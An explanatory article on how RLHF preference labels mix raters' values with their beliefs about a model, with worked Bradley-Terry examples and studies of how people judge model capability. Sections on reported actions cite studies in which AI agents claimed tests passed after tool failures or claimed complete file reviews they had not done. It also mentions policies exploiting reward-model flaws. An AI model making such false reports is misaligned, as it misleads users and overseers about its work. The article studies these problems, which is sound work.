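# Separating what raters value from what they believe about the model in reinforcement learning from human feedback

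## How do human ratings train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a fluent model that will imitate a rude forum post as readily as a careful encyclopaedia, since the text contains both. RLHF shifts the model towards the kind of answer people want. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will choose, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

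The person who compares the answers is called the rater (many papers say annotator or labeler), and the record of their choice is called a preference label. A label depends on what the rater values and on what the rater believes, both about the subject of the answer and about the model that wrote it. Two raters who want the same thing from a chatbot can therefore choose differently, and the training data records only their choices.

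Researchers first used the technique outside language, training simulated robots and players of Atari games in 2017, and later used it to improve text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied it at OpenAI to the broad mix of requests that customers were sending to the company's models. Their model, InstructGPT, is now outdated, but its three training steps are still the easiest way to see how the pipeline works.

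### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Response B attributes it to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater reads both and picks A.

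Both responses come from a model that has already been trained on example answers. In the InstructGPT project, contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This produced the starting policy, which is the usual term for the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. Raters then compared the policy's responses for each of 33,000 prompts. To save time, they ranked four to nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

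Those pairs trained the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build one by adding a final layer to a language model that outputs a score. Ouyang and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters because training the 175-billion-parameter version could be unstable.

In the last step, the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the policy's drift from its starting point, where β sets how heavily drift is penalised. Without this penalty, the policy tends to find responses that exploit flaws in the reward model's scoring.

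This last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The raters influence the policy only through the reward model, so an error the reward model learned from their labels can affect the policy's responses to prompts that no rater saw.

Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Most of these raters came from the team of about 40 contractors who had supplied the training labels, but a separate group who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Although the contractors had been screened and instructed, they agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

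### From choices to scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater will choose response A over response B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the predicted probability that a rater picks the Rayleigh answer is about 1/1.22, or 82%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores.

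Training compares that prediction with the rater's choice. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If the rater picks the Rayleigh answer, the loss is 0.20 and the scores hardly change. If the rater picks the vague answer, the loss is 1.70, and the correction is about four and a half times as large and in the opposite direction. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as the model allows.

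The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the difference from the raters' choices. If 80 raters out of 100 choose A, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. The result is the same whether the other 20 have different tastes, misread the question or hold a false belief about the physics.

A label also carries less information than it may seem to. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative on the screen. Both responses may be wrong, and the label will still mark one as preferred. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

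Some developers train the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that does this by raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so any beliefs that shaped the labels also shape the policy.

### What a label is supposed to mean

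The standard interpretation of a preference label assumes that the rater sees everything that matters about the response, judges it correctly, and reports how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model allows for some mistakes, since it predicts that raters will sometimes choose the worse response, and more often when the two are close in quality. But it has no separate term for an error that pushes many raters in the same direction.

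In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces the idea of preference behind RLHF back through economics and philosophy, and credits Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1931) with first quantifying preference and belief together. On that view, a choice reflects both how much a person wants each outcome and how likely they think it is. A reward model combines the two in a single number. Lambert adds that this number also reflects tone, length, the rater's culture and the design of the interface.

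The alternative is to treat a label as depending on both what the rater values and what the rater believes about the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for agents that act over many steps. Standard RLHF assumes that raters add up the rewards in the stretch of behaviour they are shown. A later refinement assumes that raters judge each action by how well things could go if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. The paper instead proposes that raters judge each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as the raters expect. This changes only the quantity inside the logistic formula. The paper's opening example is a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one, so applying the idea to a chatbot takes some care.

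Suppose a user attaches a report and asks a chatbot for a summary. In response A, the model says it cannot open the file and asks the user to paste in the text. In response B, it describes what such reports usually contain. One rater believes the model could not open attachments, takes A for an honest admission and chooses it. A second rater believes the model could have opened the file, takes A for a false excuse and chooses B. The two raters may not differ in how much they value honesty or helpfulness. Which of them is right depends on the tools the developer had connected to the model, which the comparison screen may not show.

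Suppose, with invented numbers, that both raters place an honest admission 2 points above the generic summary and a false excuse 2 points below it. Under Bradley-Terry, raters like the first choose A 88% of the time and raters like the second choose it 12% of the time. With equal numbers of each, A wins half the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the two responses equally, though no rater considers them equally good. If three raters in four wrongly believed that the model could open the file, the reward model would score the honest reply about 0.8 points below the generic one.

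Raters can also have mistaken beliefs about what the model has just done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early robotics experiment in which a human evaluator gave positive feedback when the robot's hand was only in front of a ball. The evaluator wanted the right behavior but was mistaken about what the robot had done.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three answers to the question of whose values a label should reflect. Raters may be extending the designers' own judgements to cases the designers have no time for. They may be giving evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. InstructGPT mostly fits the first description. Its designers wrote that they were aligning the model to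 their own preferences, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the designers. Anthropic, by contrast, largely let the crowd workers in its early work decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Coyne argues that many instructions don't specify which standards raters should apply. A rater whose job is to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to use company policy, community standards or a private view. A rater who is trying to extend the designers' judgement has to guess what the designers think, so the label also depends on the rater's beliefs about the designers.

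### How developers collect ratings now

Pairwise comparison is still the core of human preference data. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one response, on either a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected before training. Meta used the strength of preference in the loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Ordinary users also provide feedback, and may be asked to choose between two responses in a chatbot or click a thumbs-up. Anthropic lists feedback and bug reports among the possible sources of user data in the training mix for its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model.

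The interface can affect what people believe about a model. For example, Lambert writes that people are now used to models that reason before answering, so a user may think a model is less intelligent because it replied too fast.

Outside vendors handle much of the paid work. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early data thrown away. Some raters are now specialists. Anthropic uses feedback from nearly 1,000 software engineers to improve its coding tool, Claude Code, according to a June 2026 dev.ua report on a Business Insider investigation. Two of the contractors said they earn $280 for each task of building prototypes and reviewing code, which takes about an hour.

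Outsiders can check very little of this. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore mostly have to trust that a finished commercial model reflects the instructions its raters received.

The largest change since InstructGPT is that AI models now do much of the judging. A language model reads two responses and picks one, and the rest of training is unchanged. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent, and reports that AI feedback eventually became the default. An influential early version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, had a model choose between responses by applying written principles. Developers also increasingly use rubrics, which list criteria for responses to a particular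 prompt, and an AI judge checks each criterion in turn. If the prompt asks for five museum artefacts, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture, and give some weight to engaging prose.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates over AI feedback that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. The claim about human labels holds if raters' mistakes are independent, because independent mistakes cancel out over enough labels. But a misconception that many raters share does not cancel out, and more labels only make the reward model more confident in it.

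Even so, AI judges have not replaced people. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some recent research finds that the best mix sends the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic also says that the later stages of training aim at behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a written document, so people's judgement enters through its principles as well as through the comparisons.

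A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as a sum or code that has to pass a test, without human preferences. For other tasks, someone has to decide what counts as good, and an AI judge or a rubric then applies that decision to more cases. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports. For each query, the model proposes several rubrics, and an AI judge uses each one to score two reports that a person has already compared. A rubric gets its main reward when the report the person preferred scores higher. Two other rewards, for the rubric's format and quality, don't depend directly on human comparisons of reports. If the person preferred a report because its invented citations looked real, a rubric would still get the main reward for scoring that report higher.

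## What does a rater have to believe in order to judge a response?

A person who prefers a report for its invented citations may care a great deal about real ones. They have made a mistake about the report, and their values may be perfectly sound. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* puts this split into a formula. The paper treats an output as a set of features, such as real citations or readable prose, and assumes that a person likes each feature to some degree. The output's value to that person is then

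value = sum over features of (how far the feature is present × how much the person likes it).

The person's rating depends on what they think is there:

rating = sum over features of (how far the person believes the feature is present × how much the person likes it).

Suppose a rater gives real citations a weight of 3 and readable prose a weight of 1. The first report is very readable, but its citations are fake, so it is worth 1. The second has real citations and clumsier prose that earns half marks, so it is worth 3.5. If the rater believes the first report's citations are real, they score it 4 and prefer it to the second. This mistaken belief reverses the label even though the weights stay the same.

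With a language model, at least five kinds of belief can have this effect: beliefs about the world, what the model did, what it can do, whether it is honest, and what the label will teach it. The cases below are made up. The experiments cited with them mostly studied members of the public or the models themselves, so they are indirect evidence about the people who label training data.

### Is the claim true?

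A user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Response A says studies have found no link, and Response B says the habit slowly wears down the joints. Two raters both want accurate answers, but the one who grew up with the warning picks B and the one who knows the research picks A.

Reading more carefully would not help the first rater, because everything relevant is already on the screen. A mathematical proof is a harder case of the same kind. A rater can see every line and still lack the training to tell whether the argument is valid.

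People have some ability to spot false answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults chatbot answers to general questions on topics such as health, law and finance. The researchers had prompted models to write a true and a false answer to each question, and each participant saw equal numbers of the two. On a five-point scale, participants rated the true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than the false ones. But the average rating across all answers was 3.5, which puts the false answers at about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale.

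### Did the model do what it reports?

A user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug and run the tests. In response A, the assistant says it changed the code but the test runner crashed, so it doesn't know whether the tests pass. In response B, it says it fixed the bug and all the tests pass. In fact, the runner crashed both times. A rater who wants tested code and believes both reports chooses B. If the screen also showed a log of the commands, the same rater would probably choose A.

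The crashed test runner is an example from *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. When the instructions asked only for an accurate and helpful response, 22.8% of responses claimed a success for which the model had no evidence. The rate depended heavily on pressure from the user. Among the first three models tested, it was 85% on tasks that forced a choice and close to zero on neutral ones.

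Models also make false reports without such pressure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not look at every file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as looking at a file. In about 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention that it had skipped files, so a rater who saw only the final report would have had no warning.

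A rater can be wrong about what the model did and still be right about the result. In the coding case, the tests might have passed if they had run. Some raters would mind the false report itself, while others care only whether the code works, which is a difference in values. But raters who care only about the code also have a practical reason to look at the log. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

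### Could the model have known or done it?

A user asks a chatbot which platform today's 8:15 train leaves from. In response A, the chatbot says it can't see live departures and suggests checking the station board. In response B, it says platform 4. A rater who thinks the chatbot has no live data sees an honest refusal in A and a guess in B. A rater who thinks it can search the web finds A evasive and assumes the chatbot looked up the answer in B. As with the attachment the chatbot said it couldn't open, the label depends on which tools the rater thinks the chatbot had.

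Dandekar and colleagues use the term "capability belief" for what a rater expects of an agent. They suggest that the rater could be picturing the current agent, a typical agent of the kind the rater has met before, or the best that such an agent could become. Similarly, a chatbot rater who last used a chatbot before it could search the web may still picture that one. In their human study, changing what people believed about an agent also changed their preferences.

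Raters have to guess more about why a model refused when it gives no reason. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, some participants saw the chatbot say only that it was unable to answer. They rated their satisfaction with these refusals at about 1.2 out of 5, lower than for the false answers. When the chatbot refused 2 questions out of 18 and gave missing or conflicting information as the reason, satisfaction with the refusals rose to 1.9. When it refused 4 out of 18, the same explanations made no clear difference.

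Refusals barely changed participants' accuracy ratings for the chatbot's other answers. If refusals had made the chatbot look careful, participants should have trusted those answers more, and if refusals had made it look incapable, they should have trusted them less. This counts against the idea that people took the bare refusals for incompetence or evasion. The refusals may have received low marks simply because people want an answer and a refusal doesn't contain one. That would be a fact about what they value, although the middling accuracy ratings suggest that they also gave the false answers some chance of being right.

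### Does the hedge report real doubt?

A user asks when the bridge in a small town opened. In response A, the chatbot says it thinks the year was 1871 but isn't certain. In response B, it just says 1871. The date is the same, so raters can't choose on accuracy. One rater thinks the hedge reflects real doubt and prefers A, because the user will know to check. Another thinks chatbots hedge out of habit and prefers B. A third believes the doubt is real but marks A down because they take it as a sign of ignorance.

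A hedge can be true or false. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that a statement of uncertainty should mean that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. To check response A, one could therefore ask the model about the bridge twenty times. If the year keeps changing, the hedge was true, and the plain answer in B left out real uncertainty. If the model gives 1871 every time, the hedge was false. A rater who sees a single response can't run this check. Yona and colleagues think that current models convey their uncertainty poorly, which gives the suspicious rater some reason to doubt the hedge.

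A model that gives the same answer twenty times could also be repeating the same mistake. If it states a falsehood with real confidence, it is wrong but not dishonest, and raters can easily confuse error with dishonesty. Researchers can too. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), many tests that claim to measure honesty measure accuracy instead. On its own test, which measures them separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

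People treat a hedge as information about whether the speaker is right. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read messages from a worker who was placing puzzle pieces by following someone else's instructions. They put the chance that a move was correct at 78 out of 100 after a generic message, 67 after a message that described the move, and 56 after a hedged one. The hedges made people more accurate here. The worker had placed only 36% of the pieces correctly on those puzzles, and people who read hedged messages rated the correct moves about 28 points above the wrong ones, while people who read generic messages couldn't tell them apart. If the worker had hedged merely out of habit, the hedges might have lowered the ratings just as much without helping people identify the wrong moves.

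### What will the label teach?

Two raters who both want a truthful model can choose different responses because they disagree about what the model will learn from the label. For example, a user asks who taught an obscure composer. The chatbot gives a name in response A and says that it doesn't know in response B. Both raters look up the name and find that it is right. A rater who thinks the label will teach the model to get facts right will choose A, but one who suspects a lucky guess may worry that rewarding it will teach the model to guess, and choose B.

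The second rater's worry has an established argument behind it, though the argument was first made about a different kind of training. Goldberg (2023), expanding on a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, considered models trained to imitate answers written by people. Training a model to give an answer it hasn't already learned teaches it to make things up, while training it to say "I don't know" when it has learned the answer teaches it to withhold information. The people writing the examples usually can't tell whether the model has already learned the answer.

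Goldberg expected reinforcement learning to do better, because a model that keeps guessing will eventually get bad scores for its wrong guesses. On that view, the rater can safely reward the composer's name if raters catch the wrong names elsewhere. Schulman was less sure that raters would catch them. According to The Decoder's account of the talk, raters may lack the information to verify a claim, and training on human approval rewards whatever sounds right.

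Goldberg also suggested giving correct answers a high score, "I don't know" a fairly low one, and wrong answers a heavy penalty. If those scores were 1, 0 and −2, guessing would have a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model had more than a two-thirds chance of being right. A rater who picks one of two responses cannot directly set the size of that penalty, so choosing A or B also involves a guess about all the other labels.

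Beliefs about teaching overlap with beliefs about ability. In Dandekar and colleagues' account, a capability belief is about how capable the agent will be after training, so a rater who holds one is also predicting what the training will achieve.

### When the cause is something else

A label can look mistaken without any false belief behind it. Take a rater who preferred the plain answer about the bridge to the hedged one. At least five explanations fit that one click:

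| Why the rater chose the plain answer | What would change the choice |
|---|---|
| Belief: the rater thinks the model's hedges are empty | Evidence that they track real doubt |
| Taste: the rater finds hedges tiresome even when they are accurate | A less tiresome wording |
| Inattention: the rater missed the hedge | A second, slower reading |
| No opinion: the rater didn't care but had to click something | Almost anything, including the order on the screen |
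| Instruction: the guidelines tell raters to mark hedges down | New guidelines |

A researcher can test whether a choice depends on a belief by telling the rater the truth and seeing whether the choice changes. Existing datasets rarely include such a test. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found in preference data that raters were biased against hedges but did not favor emphatic wording. That pattern fits both of the first two rows. Taste and belief can also be hard to separate in one rater, who may have come to dislike hedges after reading too many empty ones. If the dislike persists after the rater sees good evidence about this particular model, it makes sense to treat it as taste, however it began.

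A rater who rewards effort is a harder case. Such a rater might give a half-right proof 4 out of 5 because it came from a small model, but give a large model 2 for the same proof. Research on training simulated agents and robots has found something similar. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports that the scores people gave a learning agent depended on how it was currently behaving. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes how a trainer may generously reward an action that is only slightly better than usual, then stop once the agent does it regularly. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes another pattern, in which the trainer praises a poor action to encourage progress and criticises the same action after the agent has improved.

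The same test helps with the proof. If the rater lowers the score from 4 to 2 on learning that the large model wrote it, the 4 depended on a belief about ability, and probably also on a belief that praise would help the small model improve. A rater who keeps the 4 because they think any honest attempt deserves credit is expressing a value. The distinction matters more for absolute scores than for comparisons, since an allowance that raises both scores equally doesn't change which response the rater prefers.

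Inattention can lead to false beliefs. A rater who skims a report might notice tidy footnotes and conclude that the research was careful. Other hurried raters will probably conclude the same, whereas accidental clicks involve no belief and tend to cancel out over many labels.

A rater with no opinion differs from one with a false belief, because there is no belief to correct. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply to RLHF many earlier survey studies in which people answered questions they had no view on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater scoring a chatbot's routine greeting may likewise have no view. The paper separates this from the case where raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. These raters can agree on all the facts and still give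 different labels, and each will look consistent if asked again.

Instructions can make it unnecessary for a rater to form a particular belief about the model. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring honesty from 1 to 5. It gives "I don't know" a 3 and a confident, entirely wrong answer a 1. A model that confidently states a falsehood it sincerely believes therefore gets the lowest score, while one that pretends not to know something gets the same 3 as one that really doesn't know. Whoever applies the prompt has to judge whether the answer is correct and how confident it sounds, but not whether the model was being honest.

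### Whose judgement is the label?

How much harm a rater's false belief does also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the developer wants the rater to play: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence, or exercising authority.

When raters apply the designers' judgement on their behalf, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with, and a rater's most damaging false belief is one about what the designers want. A rater who thinks the company wants caution when it wants directness will consistently mislabel responses. A false belief about the world counts as an error only if the designers don't share it. If they also think that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a rater who endorses a warning about it has judged as they would have. Coyne allows that designers may mainly want labels to track the facts. In that case, they should choose raters for their knowledge, and any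 factual mistake by a rater counts as an error.

When the rater's job is to give evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, a false belief makes the evidence worse. Coyne points to Condorcet's jury theorem as a reason for collecting many such judgements. If each of 101 raters has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception cuts each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding more raters will lower that further.

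Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks, and correcting their false beliefs can make that evidence less accurate. Suppose many people find a phrase offensive because of a false story about its origin. A rater who believes the story and reports that the phrase is offensive has described the community accurately. If the developer corrects the raters first, they may stop noticing that many others still find the phrase offensive.

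Authority differs from both in that the label counts because of who the raters are, a random or representative group of the public to whom the developer has handed part of the decision. Coyne gives the example of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne lets the public decide whether the chatbot should take a stance. Some raters may vote for silence because they wrongly believe the result was fraudulent. The developer could discard those votes as mistaken if the raters were there to give evidence, but if they have authority, the votes count within limits. Coyne says that a rater's discretion need not be unlimited and that the view has to be reasonable. It is debatable whether a view based on a plain falsehood is reasonable.

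The developer can still inform these raters before they vote, much as a court informs a jury. This is especially important for beliefs about what the model did. A member of the public may vote for the response that reports passing tests when the tests never passed, and showing them the log first lets them judge what the model actually did. Discarding their vote afterwards would take back the authority the developer had given them.

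Coyne thinks different questions call for raters to play different roles, and recommends splitting the rating task accordingly. A developer can't screen raters for agreement with its own staff and also claim that the public decided. Screening out people with false beliefs carries a similar risk, because the developer decides which beliefs are false.

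## Are people's beliefs about what a model can do accurate, and do they change ratings?

Some beliefs about a model are easy to check. If a person expects a chatbot to answer a question correctly, researchers can ask it the question. Several groups have tested such beliefs, mostly with members of the public recruited online and mostly on models that are now old. Paid raters may see far more of one model's output than these participants did.

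### Predicting where a model will succeed

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one of a model's answers to another. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to puzzles about who is playing where after a series of swaps.

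For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their beliefs about the model, so the researchers focused later rounds of the survey on pairs that were likely to change people's minds. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, could predict fairly well from the text of two questions whether a person would revise their beliefs. It predicted revisions more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

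These generalisations resemble the ones people make about each other. Someone who can work out an economic quantity can nearly always do a sum with small numbers. The model Llama-2 70B got the economics question right but the sum wrong. People who had seen its correct economics answer had become more confident that it would get the sum right.

Mistaken beliefs about what a model can do can make a stronger model less useful than a weaker one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. After a few trials, a user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic, but concludes that the second is good at mathematics in general and gives it all three kinds of question. The first model answers all its questions correctly. If the three kinds are equally common, the second gets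 a third of its questions wrong, even though it can answer every question the first can.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their results. For each question, the score gives

credit = b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong,

where b is the person's belief that the model will be right. The weight α depends on how cautious the user is. A user who hands over a question only when at least 50% sure has an α of 1, and one who wants to be 99% sure has an α of 99. The team then rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1.

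For the 50% user, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca had the worst, at 0.466. For the 99% user, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. The 99% user's score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out wrong. Judging from these scores, people gave those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them.

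The reversal is therefore slight. A gap of 0.013 from 500 sampled pairs of questions could be due to chance. The calculation also relies on BERT's predictions of what people would believe, because nobody gave these models real work. The calculus example still shows that a stronger model can do worse than a weaker one in principle, but it is less clear that this hurt GPT-4 much in practice.

### Why people guess wrong

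One explanation is that people assume the problems they find hard are also hard for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for people, though their expectations fell only about half as steeply as they did for another person. A failure on an easy problem also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one.

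The same study included a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Parents saw mistakes from real conversations that other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were understandable, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were less like anything a sensible person would say, and these reduced trust in the chatbot by 75% more than the understandable ones. A rater who has just seen a bizarre mistake may likewise start to doubt unrelated answers.

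Practice with an AI doesn't always correct people's beliefs about what it can do. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People were better at the easy problems and the AI was better at the hard ones, so the best strategy was to divide the work. Yet 34% of participants ended up giving every problem to the AI when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain black box. An earlier experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI's abilities at different tasks to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

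People also misjudge what a model would choose where there is no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked participants to make a series of economic decisions, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also leaned towards the participant's own choice. The paper describes both tendencies with one formula:

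predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (model's choice − average human choice).

An accurate predictor has ρ = 0 and r = 1. In a made-up example, people would put an average of $50 into a risky investment, and the model would put in $30. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.25, a bold participant who would invest $80 predicts that the model will invest $60. A cautious participant who would invest $20 predicts $30 and happens to be right.

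Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate. If raters expect a model to share their preferences, two raters who want different things will also tend to hold different beliefs about the model, which makes it harder to tell whether their labels differ because of their values or their beliefs.

### Judging whether an answer is right

A rater usually has the answer on the screen and doesn't need to predict it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read a model's answer to a question, along with its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model assigned to its answer. Users don't normally see this probability.

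People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, probably in part because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high on this set without being wrong about chatbots in general.

The participants' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is more relevant to preference labels. Overestimating two responses equally doesn't stop a rater from choosing the better one, but a rater who can't tell them apart will choose on some other ground. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, GPT-3.5's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time, and GPT-4o mini's was higher 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only about 59% of the time with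 either model, when guessing would give 50%. Participants did respond to other things, including how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making them any better at spotting errors.

Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better than others at judging the model's answers on it, though few of them had real expertise. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, they agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right less often than the model. A specialist rater could well do better. Participants also saw only one answer at a time, whereas a rater who sees two conflicting answers to the same question may realize that at least one of them is wrong.

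### How quickly a belief goes out of date

Even an accurate belief about what models can do may soon become outdated. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. The belief that models could not do this kind of task was accurate in March but badly wrong by November. Because performance depends partly on the setup, a rater can also know which model wrote a response and still be unsure what it could do.

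Raters are especially likely to have outdated beliefs, since they often judge an unreleased model and most of what they know about models comes from earlier ones. None of the studies above asked people to predict the performance of a model from 2026. He and colleagues revised their paper in April 2026, but their participants were predicting the performance of GPT-4o. It is therefore unclear whether people now tend to expect too much or too little of the newest models. The tendency to judge a model by human standards may persist as models change, because it comes from the people making the predictions.

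### Do beliefs change the label? The driving experiment

A false belief about a model can harm the training data only if it affects raters' choices. The most direct evidence that it does is a human study by Dandekar and colleagues (first published in 2025, revised in 2026), which used simulated driving.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower vehicle. The second group's video began from the same position, but the car drifted across lanes and crashed. The third group saw no video. The researchers told participants that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car, so that they would think about how the car might behave later as well as what the clips showed.

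Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed the car driving legally along the same route for the same length of time. In one clip the car drove faster, with less room for error, and in the other it drove more cautiously. For example, it might overtake a slow driver on a single-lane road in one clip and wait behind that driver in the other. The overtaking succeeds, so a rater who judges only what is on the screen has good reason to prefer it, but one who doubts that the car could do it safely again has a reason to prefer waiting.

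The study began with 259 participants. The researchers kept only the 146 who strongly preferred the good driving, with extreme confidence, in two obvious test pairs, one involving a crash and the other a car that ran a red light. They then removed a few people at random to make equal groups of 46. For each remaining person, they averaged only the answers that the person had marked as extremely confident.

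| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.033 |
| Safe video against unsafe video | 0.015 |
| Unsafe video against no video | 0.229 |
| Safe video against no video | 0.847 |

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the car drive well did. Dandekar and colleagues call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crash will have the more cautious average about two times in three, leaving ties aside.

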